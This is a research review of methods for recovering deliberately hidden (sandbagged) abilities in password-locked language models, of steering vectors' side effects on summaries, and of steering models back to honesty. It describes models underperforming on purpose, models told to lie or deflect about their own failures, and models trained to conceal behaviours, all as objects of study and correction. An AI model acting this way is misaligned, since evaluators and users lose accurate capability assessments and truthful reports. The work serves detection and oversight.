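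Fine-tuning was very effective. When the task required a long answer, such as a computer program, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a long answer. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when there were no demonstrations but answers could be checked. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer that training could reward.

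In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with other ways of recovering hidden abilities. In their tests, prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities, but adding steering vectors could not. Only fine-tuning worked for code. They therefore recommended fine-tuning. They also built a password lock that is harder to bypass, using circuit-breaking, which trains the model to push its activations far from their usual values, in this case whenever the password is missing.

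### How a graft works

A year later, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different kind of steering. Instead of adding a fixed amount to an activation, a graft sets one component of it to a fixed value, whatever it was before. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 40 questions through the locked model twice, once with the password and once without, and record the activation of the last token at each layer.
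2. Compute a difference-in-means vector *v* of length 1 for each layer, pointing from the runs without the password to those with it.
3. Measure how far the activations with the password extend along *v*, on average. This number is the reference, *t*.
4. Choose up to five layers, one at a time, by finding where a graft brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those it gives with the password.
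5. Ask new questions without the password, and at each chosen layer set every token's component along *v* to *t*.

The last step changes each activation as follows, where *h* · *v* is the current component along *v*:

*h* → *h* + (*t* − *h* · *v*)*v*

If *v* is (0, 1) and *t* is 5, the graft turns (3, 1) into (3, 5) and (0, 9) into (0, 5). It raises the first activation by 4 along *v* and lowers the second by 4, which adding a fixed vector could not do. A graft applied to the output of a single linear layer would equal a bias change plus a rank-one weight change. It is therefore more flexible than a steering vector, but it still contains no information about any particular question.

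Le and colleagues measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that the graft recovers:

share recovered = (accuracy with graft − locked accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

The experiment tested eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school science questions. On every model, the graft recovered between 94 and 101% of the gap in accuracy with and without the password. It averaged about 98%, compared with 99% for fine-tuning. In the smallest model the gap was 80 percentage points, so a 98% recovery restored about 78 of them. Figures above 100% mean that the model did slightly better than with the password, which can easily happen by chance on 100 questions. Random directions recovered almost nothing, and the graft did not reduce accuracy when the password was present.

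The value of *t* matters because the lock releases abruptly. In the smallest model, the average component along *v* was −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised the component, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way between the locked and unlocked averages, which would be around 31 on this scale, and then jumped. Setting the component to zero, a common way to remove a behaviour, leaves it below that point, and this recovered only 34% of the accuracy gap. Across the eleven models, zeroing recovered between 6% and 101%.

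Le and colleagues also use the switch to explain why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*, since a vector that adds too little would also stop short. This is plausible, but their comparison on the eleven models doesn't include an ordinary steering vector. A vector strong enough to cover the whole distance from −28 to 68 might also have worked.

### Where grafting works only partly or fails

The results were less uniform beyond the eleven main models.

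| Hidden ability | Share recovered by grafting |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, eleven password-locked models | 94 to 101% |
| Multiple choice, two Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* | 94% and 99% |
| Multiple choice, a Gemma-2 9B model locked in the same way | 44% |
| Multiple choice, five models told by a prompt to answer badly | 24 to 100% |
| Code, three models specialised in programming | 92 to 105% |
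| Code, one general model | 39% |
| Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model | −11% |
| Circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, coherent text only | 35% |

The two Mistral results are the best evidence against the earlier conclusion about steering, because Le and colleagues used the same models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. For code, Le and colleagues built their own locks, and zeroing alone undid much of the locks' effect on two of the three specialised models. The locks in *The Elicitation Game* may be harder to undo. The graft also damaged the general model, whose success rate with the password present fell by 22 percentage points. For these reasons, it is too early to say that steering matches fine-tuning for code.

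Circuit-breaking defeated both the graft and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on Le and colleagues' version. Multiple-choice scores can make a method look much better than it is. On the released version, the graft seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 35% when the model wrote freely, because much of its text was incoherent.

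*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, proposes an explanation for this failure. In this account, the early layers of a locked model write a signal to underperform into the stream of activations, and a later layer reads the signal and determines the answer. A graft made too early has no lasting effect because the next layers write the signal again, and one made too late can't change an answer that is already determined. There is usually a range of layers in between where a graft at a single layer is enough. Such grafts recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit-breaking, with a median recovery of 96%.

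Circuit-breaking leaves no point at which correcting the signal alone would help, because each layer in a whole band changes the signal and the rest of the activation at the same time. The researchers still restored the ability in all three of their circuit-broken models by reusing what the model had stored while reading the password. This is good evidence that the lock hides the ability without erasing it, but an evaluator who doesn't have the password can't use the method as they tested it.

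### Steering from correct answers alone

Reference-grafting has a similar problem. It takes its direction and reference value from runs in which the model performs honestly, and the evaluator of a sandbagging model has no such runs. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) replaces them with questions whose correct answers the evaluator already knows.

For each question, the method sets target logits for the four answer letters. It leaves the wrong answers' logits unchanged and sets the correct answer's logit 5 above the highest of them, which makes the correct answer about 148 times as likely as the most likely wrong one. The method then searches for a single shift that, when added at one layer, moves the activations for all the questions towards their targets. It does this in 40 small steps, each time recalculating how changes to the activations would affect the logits and keeping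 only the five directions with the largest effect. The average shifted activation then replaces the honest one in an ordinary graft.

Steering based on 40 answered questions raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning a LoRA on the same questions raised it to 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. Forty answers to four-choice questions contain only 80 bits of information, far too little to teach a model school science, so both methods must have brought out knowledge that was already there.

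Following the targets too closely made the results worse. A version that met them almost exactly scored 92% on the questions it had used but only 61% on new ones. Results were also uneven when there were few examples. With four answered questions, Activation Flow scored 78% on the password-locked Llama model, compared with 57% for fine-tuning. On the Mistral model prompted to answer badly, it scored 54%, compared with 71% for fine-tuning.

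The new directions were almost at right angles to those from honest runs, and they unlocked two models on which a single-layer graft from honest runs had failed. So a direction that unlocks a model may not be the one the model uses to hide its abilities. Tan and colleagues tested Activation Flow only on multiple-choice questions and not on circuit-broken models, so it has not been tested on the cases where reference-grafting failed.

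### What an evaluator has to supply

The methods differ more in what they require than in how well they do on simple locks.

| Method | Material | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions or worked examples | Text input |
| Fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations, from one to several hundred | Training |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to check answers | Training |
| Reference-grafting | Two to five questions run both honestly and locked, with no answer key | Activations |
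| Activation Flow | About 4 to 40 correct answers, plus unanswered questions | Activations and gradients |

A graft takes almost no compute to run once the evaluator has chosen the layers, but choosing them requires running the model many times. Activation Flow requires calculating gradients, as fine-tuning does, but for a model with 7 billion parameters it produces only 3,584 numbers at one layer, compared with 10.1 million for the LoRA.

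The honest runs for a graft can come from a subject other than the dangerous one. Le and colleagues used a direction from school science questions to recover almost all of the hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. When they estimated the direction without using the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

Fine-tuning is not always reliable either. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested the password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* using a small number of demonstrations. Full fine-tuning reached only 28% accuracy on one model and 18% on the other, while prompting with five worked examples reached 58% and 51%. The shortage of demonstrations probably explains most of this, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that multiple-choice locks take hundreds of demonstrations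 to remove.

Niyigaba and colleagues also froze the model's weights and trained small edits to selected attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part. These edits reached 52% on both models, and their results varied less between runs than those of fine-tuning. An evaluator with few demonstrations therefore has good reason to try several methods and trust the highest score.

### Artificial locks and real underperformance

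Nobody knows how closely these locks resemble sandbagging that developers did not intend. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a very simple rule, whereas a real model's reasons for holding back might depend on context in complicated ways. They also trained their models specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training.

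Le and colleagues made one lock somewhat more realistic by using reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the prompt suggested that they were being tested. The lock had no fixed password, and the test prompts used wording that the models had not seen in training. Grafting still recovered 95 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. But with a version trained to write its answers freely, in three of four usable runs they could not recover the ability without spoiling the text.

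Steering can also fail when the direction comes from a different type of lock. A direction taken from a model prompted to answer badly had no effect on a password-locked model, so an evaluator can't build a lock in the laboratory, extract its direction and expect it to work on a model that underperforms for some other reason. Activation Flow avoids this problem by working on the suspect model directly, but it needs correct answers, which evaluators may not have if the hidden ability exceeds their own. Good demonstrations for fine-tuning would be just as hard to find.

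## Steering the style and topic of summaries, and what it costs in quality

Most of the evidence on recovering hidden abilities comes from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick a letter. Summaries are a harder test because they have to stay fluent and true to the source for several sentences. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used steering vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Moderate steering strengths changed most of these properties with little loss of quality, but higher strengths produced summaries with made-up facts and repeated words. Combining a fairly weak vector with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality.

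### Thirteen models and eleven strengths

The researchers tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. The models wrote one-sentence summaries of chat conversations, three-sentence summaries of news articles and ten-sentence summaries of scientific papers, usually for 250 texts per setting.

Braun and colleagues computed each steering vector as the difference in mean activations between two sets of paired examples, taken at the last token. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, they used 100 pairs of texts written by Claude 3 Sonnet that differed mainly in the property being steered. For each of 50 news topics, they used 49 pairs, each containing a description of that topic and a description of one of the others. They added the vectors at middle-to-late layers, at eleven strengths from −5 to 5.

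Unlike in AxBench, the vectors kept their original length, so a strength of 1 adds the whole average difference between two kinds of text, such as simple and complex. Suppose complex texts average −1 along the readability direction and simple texts average 3. The vector then has a length of 4. A strength of 1 moves a typical complex text's activation from −1 to 3, the average for simple texts, but a strength of 5 moves it to 19.

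The researchers used automatic measures to score the four properties. They assessed each summary's quality by comparing it with a reference summary and by calculating what share of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct. For example, "the carrot the carrot the carrot" contains five pairs but only two distinct ones, so it scores 0.4.

### Readability across the range

As a check on these measures, GPT-5 mini rated a sample of 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency. Positive steering strengths push the summaries towards simpler language.

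| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
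| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the useful change happens between steering strengths of −1 and 0.5. Going from 0 to −1 lowers simplicity by 0.63, and lowers fluency and faithfulness by only 0.04 each. Going from −1 to −1.5 lowers simplicity by just 0.03 more, but lowers fluency by 0.22 and faithfulness by 0.17. A positive strength of 0.5 already makes the text about as simple as it will get. At 5, the summaries are less simple than with no steering, probably because garbled text is hard to read.

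The safe range of steering strengths depends on the property being steered. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, summaries matched the reference summaries about equally well at sentiment-steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but toxicity steering sharply reduced the match above 1. Toxic language hardly appeared until the strength reached 2, and by then the text was collapsing into repeated insults. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training. Larger models generally kept their quality at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

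### Invented facts

Strong steering can make a summary contradict its source. One news article described criticism of the airline Finnair, which had wrongly said that it did not fly over Ukraine. A small Llama model, steered with a positive sentiment vector at a strength of 1.5, wrote in its summary that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers.

Human reviewers counted such contradictions in 25 summaries per setting.

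| Model and property | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All eight steered counts are higher than the unsteered ones, although the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Sentiment steering did more harm than readability steering, perhaps because it is easier for a model to simplify bad news without changing the facts than to make it cheerful.

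Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage, in which invented facts appear first and repetition dominates at higher strengths. The readability ratings don't show such a clear order, since fluency and faithfulness both start to fall noticeably between strengths 1 and 1.5. The reviewers did not count contradictions at lower strengths, so their figures can't be used to determine the strength at which invented facts first appear.

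### Vectors, prompts and both together

The prompts added a short instruction, such as one to use simple language or emphasise positive outcomes. The next table compares these prompts with steering vectors for the smallest Llama model on news articles. The topic score measures how much of the topic's vocabulary appears, sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and reading level is a US school grade. For reading level, "encouraging" means asking for simpler text.

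| Property | Vector, −2 | Vector, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector, 1 | Vector, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector has about the same effect as an encouraging prompt. A strength of 2 shifts topic and sentiment much more, but quality falls in that range. Prompts had almost no effect on quality, and in larger models they controlled the text about as well as vectors did.

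Combining a steering vector with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. On the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move sentiment by 0.5, while a vector with a matching prompt needed a strength of only 0.5. Because the prompt also shifts the sentiment, the vector can stay weak enough to do little damage to quality. When used to steer readability, the combination made one Llama model describe the same debt crisis as either "a global economic calamity" or "a big economic problem".

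The advantage disappears at high strengths, where combining the two methods can damage summaries more than using a vector alone. At moderate strengths, safety training prevented toxic summaries when either method was used alone, but not when the two were combined.

Other tests of steering vectors on summaries have been less encouraging. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors taken from prompts that ask for a particular style. Their effect dropped significantly on summaries and emails, and the text became less coherent as the researchers combined more vectors, up to four.

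### Why a large vector does damage

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), gives the same explanation as Xu and colleagues: a large vector can push activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle in training. The damage can also build up from token to token in a long answer.

Xu and colleagues express this idea as a validity factor, *D*, which shrinks as steering moves activations away from the usual region. A simplified version of their formula for a strength *m* is:

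effect on the trait = *a* × *m* × *D*, where *D* = 1 ÷ (1 + *m*²/*L*)

Here *a* is how well the vector matches the trait, and *L* sets how slowly validity falls as strength increases. If *a* is 1 and *L* is 4, raising the strength from 1 to 2 to 5 lowers the validity factor from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.14, while the effect rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and then falls to 0.69. Simplicity in the summaries followed a similar pattern. Coherence depends mainly on *D*, so it starts to fall before the effect peaks.

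*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured the size of the push relative to the normal length of an activation at the same layer. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, larger pushes made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a large push could also do harm in other ways.

A steering vector can carry unwanted traits along with the intended one. Braun and colleagues found little of this among their four properties, except that steering for toxicity also made summaries more negative, though steering for sentiment did not make them more toxic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined 67 behaviours in three models and found that side effects were widespread and, as in that case, often ran in only one direction. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of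 these effects, so comparing vectors is a poor way to predict them.

Multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage from steering. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering usually changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5%. Raj chose steering strengths to keep losses on three multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need written working, still fell by 10.2 points on average. Each model answered only 64 of these problems per setting, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a statistically clear drop, so the average is more informative than any single result.

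Steering can also fail to control free writing. Raj's hallucination vectors steered multiple-choice answers both towards and away from hallucination, but in open-ended answers, steering in either direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Braun and colleagues found that skipping steering at tokens where the activation already shows enough of the wanted property reduced the damage to quality but also weakened control.

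### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared base versions of four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The researchers used prompts, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods to try to bring 60 concepts, such as carrots and golf, into responses to general requests like "Tell a story".

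When steering worked on base models, it usually made the text much less fluent. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On instruction-tuned models, the steered text stayed fluent and followed the request but mostly left out the concept, so its concept score was barely higher than the unsteered model's. Prompting and LoRA were better than steering at adding concepts but worse at removing toxicity. The researchers used only simple prompts, though, and a more elaborate one might have helped.

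Resistance to steering in instruction-tuned models would be a serious limitation, since most deployers use them. But it can't be universal, because AxBench and Raj both steered instruction-tuned models successfully. The difference may lie in the method and the task. For example, Macocco and colleagues applied their difference-in-means vectors to the output of each layer's attention part, while Braun and colleagues added theirs to the main stream of activations. A story also doesn't have to include a carrot, whereas every summary has some level of readability that a vector can shift. The results for model size differ too, with larger models easier to steer in Braun and colleagues' summary experiments but harder in Macocco and colleagues' tests.

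The same experiments cast doubt on perplexity, a common measure of fluency based on how predictable a text is to a language model. Lower scores are meant to indicate more fluent text, but perplexity had zero correlation with a judge's fluency ratings. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" scored 4.3, while the fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.3. The ratio of different words to total words was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.81. This problem does not affect Raj's Wikipedia test, which measured how well the steered model predicted text written by people.

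### Forgetting under fine-tuning

Braun and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on summaries. The closest comparison on a single scale is Yang and colleagues' concept tests on the smaller Gemma model, which suggest that fine-tuning damages output in a different way than steering does. Full fine-tuning raised the concept score by 1.17 and cut relevance to the question by 0.68, but cut fluency by only 0.10. LoRA had a much larger effect on the concept than difference-in-means did, yet it cut fluency far less, by just 0.03.

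Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call forgetting. An average score can hide it. If a model gets 80% of questions right both before and after training, it may still have gone from right to wrong on 10% of them and from wrong to right on another 10%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that change from right to wrong, and subtract the number expected from guessing. For questions with *k* options, the share to subtract is:

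(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options, this is about 1.3% in the example, which leaves 8.7% as forgetting. Some of that knowledge may still be in the model but harder to bring out.

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though it was higher for knowledge and culture and generally lower in larger models. Some kinds of training also produced large gains in mathematics and logic.

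Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose has similar results, with exceptions. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a memory-saving form of LoRA to teach an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to write code in FORM, a language for algebra. The model lost 2.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.5 on GSM8K. In *Aletheia* (2026), standard LoRA changed MMLU scores by −2.0 to +1.3 points on the seven models that had scored above chance.

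Forgetting was worse in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained models on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on outside tests by an average of 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data. LoRA lowered them by an average of 6.0 points, so changing fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting. LoRA's losses on a test of instruction-following reached 11.1 and 14.1 points.

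*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both did equally well on the new task. Models forgot more when training moved their output probabilities on that task further from the original values. Damage from steering also grows with the size of the change, but a developer can reduce it without retraining by lowering the steering strength.

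## Steering a model back to honesty under hostile instructions

Lowering the steering strength limits the damage to an answer but also weakens the effect. Another option, which Braun and colleagues tried on summaries, is to steer only the tokens that need correcting. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used this approach on models whose system prompt told them to lie. It restored much of their honesty, and one version reduced capability only slightly. The same steering vector also reduced lying in a game and in a model that fine-tuning had made dishonest. However, other experiments show that fixed vectors often fail when conditions change and that models can learn to notice steering.

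### Correcting only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues collected honest and dishonest answers to the same questions and trained a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The probe supplies a direction *v* of length 1, which points from dishonest towards honest activations, and a threshold *m*, the point along that direction where the probe's verdict changes. For each token, the researchers measure how far the activation *h* already extends along *v*:

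*p* = *h* · *v*

If *p* is at least *m*, the token stays as it is. Otherwise, one of two methods corrects it. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target *s*, which lies α standard deviations above the average for honest answers:

*h* → *h* + (*s* − *p*)*v*

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects the token across the threshold, so the size of the push depends on how far below it the token was:

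*h* → *h* + 2α(*m* − *p*)*v*

StTP resembles the graft that Le and colleagues used on locked models, except that the graft resets every token, including those already above the target.

Suppose that along *v*, honest answers average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest answers average 0, and the threshold is 2. Plain addition at a strength of 1 adds 4, the difference between the two averages, to every token. With α set to 2, StTP has a target of 5. With α set to 1, StMP moves a token that is below the threshold to the same distance above it.

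| Starting position | Plain addition | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The last token was already on the honest side, but plain addition still pushes it far beyond the honest average.

The Llama honesty experiments used much higher strengths, 4 for plain addition and StMP and 36 for StTP. At a strength of 4, StMP moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it. StTP's target of 36 standard deviations above the average is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Even so, these methods control the choice of tokens more tightly than the size of the shift.

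### Owning up to a mistake

In each of 112 test scenarios, a system prompt gave the model a role and described a failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Each prompt had a hostile version, which ended with an instruction to deflect, and an honest version, which ended with an instruction to report truthfully. The affected user then asked about the failure. A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100, counting omissions as dishonesty, and scored coherence separately.

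| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen3.6-27B honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Hostile prompt, plain addition | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Hostile prompt, StTP | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Hostile prompt, StMP | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

No method fully reversed the effect of the hostile instruction. Plain addition did as well as StTP on Llama and better on Qwen, so the selective methods are preferable only if they have milder side effects. StMP reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy the least, from 82.2% to 78.9%, while plain addition reduced it to about 69% and StTP to 65.8%. But StMP recovered only 55% of Llama's lost honesty.

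StTP did so badly on MMLU with Llama because many activations from ordinary questions fell below the honesty threshold, so it steered text that had nothing to do with lying. With Qwen, it lost only about 0.6 points. A developer would therefore need to check the threshold on everyday requests as well as on honest and dishonest answers.

These results come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached just 42 with either selective method. Much of the benefit seems to come from weakening the hostile instruction as the model processes it.

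The advantage of selective steering was clearest on toxicity. With a system prompt that called for insults, plain addition at a strength of 3 raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, close to the normal 89. But on ordinary requests, at the same strength and a nearby layer, a judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The selective methods, StTP and StMP, raised non-toxicity to 83 and 79, and the judge preferred their answers 44% to 53% of the time at every strength.

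Plain addition also led to the most repetition in longer conversations, and StMP to the least. All three methods maintained the model's honesty over five turns, and none measurably slowed it down. They require access to the activations and a new search for the best layer on each model.

### Lying to win, and lying after fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty vector on three kinds of dishonesty outside their own scenarios. The first test used MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. The second used Among Us, a social deduction game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors. For the third, they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions as well (an effect called emergent misalignment).

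| Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Impostors' win rate in Among Us | 51% | 5% | 20% |
| MASK honesty score after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

The effect is large in Among Us, where lying is part of the task. Herbster and colleagues attribute it to honesty, arguing that the selective methods cause no measurable loss of capability. That is hard to reconcile with StTP's 16-point loss on MMLU with the same model. Some of the fall to 5% may come from worse play, so the 20% for StMP is better evidence of the effect of honesty alone.

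After the harmful fine-tuning, steering raised the honesty score above the original model's 56.3%, but it cut the rate of misaligned answers by only about half. That rate had been zero before the fine-tuning. An honesty vector can make a damaged model more truthful without fully repairing the rest of its behaviour.

Further training may work better than steering. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared the two on a misaligned model that works with images and text. Fine-tuning it again on harmless answers cut its misalignment score from 71 to 41, a larger reduction than steering achieved. Herbster and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic evaluation in which steering improved honesty only weakly and fine-tuning did better. They attribute their own stronger steering results to better training examples and a careful choice of layer, but they did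 not compare steering with fine-tuning.

### Old directions in retrained models

The vector in these tests came from the original Llama, before the harmful fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues suggest that a vector from a trusted checkpoint (a saved version of the model) remains usable after later training. If so, a developer could extract one vector and use it to check or correct every later version.

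A second piece of evidence comes from AuditBench, a benchmark of models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to find out what each model is hiding. It succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases with the honesty vector as a tool, compared with 35 to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool and 42 to 44% without steering.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports similar evidence over a much longer stretch of training. Vectors for traits such as impoliteness, extracted early in pretraining, could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model. This held for both OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B, although instruction tuning made OLMo-3 somewhat harder to steer.

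Herbster and colleagues also infer that harmful fine-tuning "does not rotate the honesty direction". Successful steering is weak evidence for this, because Activation Flow showed that very different directions can have the same effect. Both honesty tests also started from the same Llama model, and nobody had trained the models to resist this vector. Circuit-breaking, which defeated reference-grafting, shows that training can make a direction much less useful. A trusted vector is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental damage, but it may not work on a model that someone has trained to defeat it.

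### Switches and floors

StTP and StMP decide token by token whether to steer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, let the subject of the request decide instead. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector to detect a type of request and a behaviour vector to change the response:

*h* → *h* + α*v* if the activation's similarity to the condition vector passes a threshold, and no change otherwise

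Once the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step. Lee and colleagues used this to make models refuse harmful requests, because adding a refusal vector without a condition makes a model refuse harmless ones too. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. That increase would still mean 14,000 more refusals per million harmless requests.

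A deployer can combine several conditions with "or", and can also reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. But conditions based on topic are a poor defence against lying, because a model can lie about any subject. The refusal test also used a fixed set of 450 harmful prompts, so it gives little evidence of how the method would perform against skilled attackers.

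*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, Oxford and elsewhere, instead sets a floor on a model's activation along one direction. To find that direction, the researchers had models answer questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for answers fully in character. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, models drifted away from the Assistant end without any jailbreak. They mostly stayed near it in conversations about coding and writing.

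Lu and colleagues call their remedy activation capping, although the formula sets a minimum, τ:

*h* → *h* − min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)*v*

In the earlier example, a floor of 2 would raise the tokens at −1 and 1.5 to 2 and leave the one at 6 unchanged. This is a smaller correction than StTP or StMP would make, but the researchers had to apply it at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions along the axis in a large set of in-character and out-of-character answers.

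Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the setting by comparing results on these same tests, which may make capping look slightly better than it is. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time on the unsteered models, so more than a quarter would still succeed after a 60% reduction. Capping is therefore more convincing as a way to steady ordinary conversations than as a defence against attackers.

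The floor also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. English was the only language in which the model's normal state lay above the English floor. In the other 30, capping would alter normal answers, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues measured positions along the axis but did not run the capped model, so the effect on the quality of those answers is uncertain.

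### The same vector during use and during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers can subtract the sycophancy vector while the model is in use. In preventative steering, they add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

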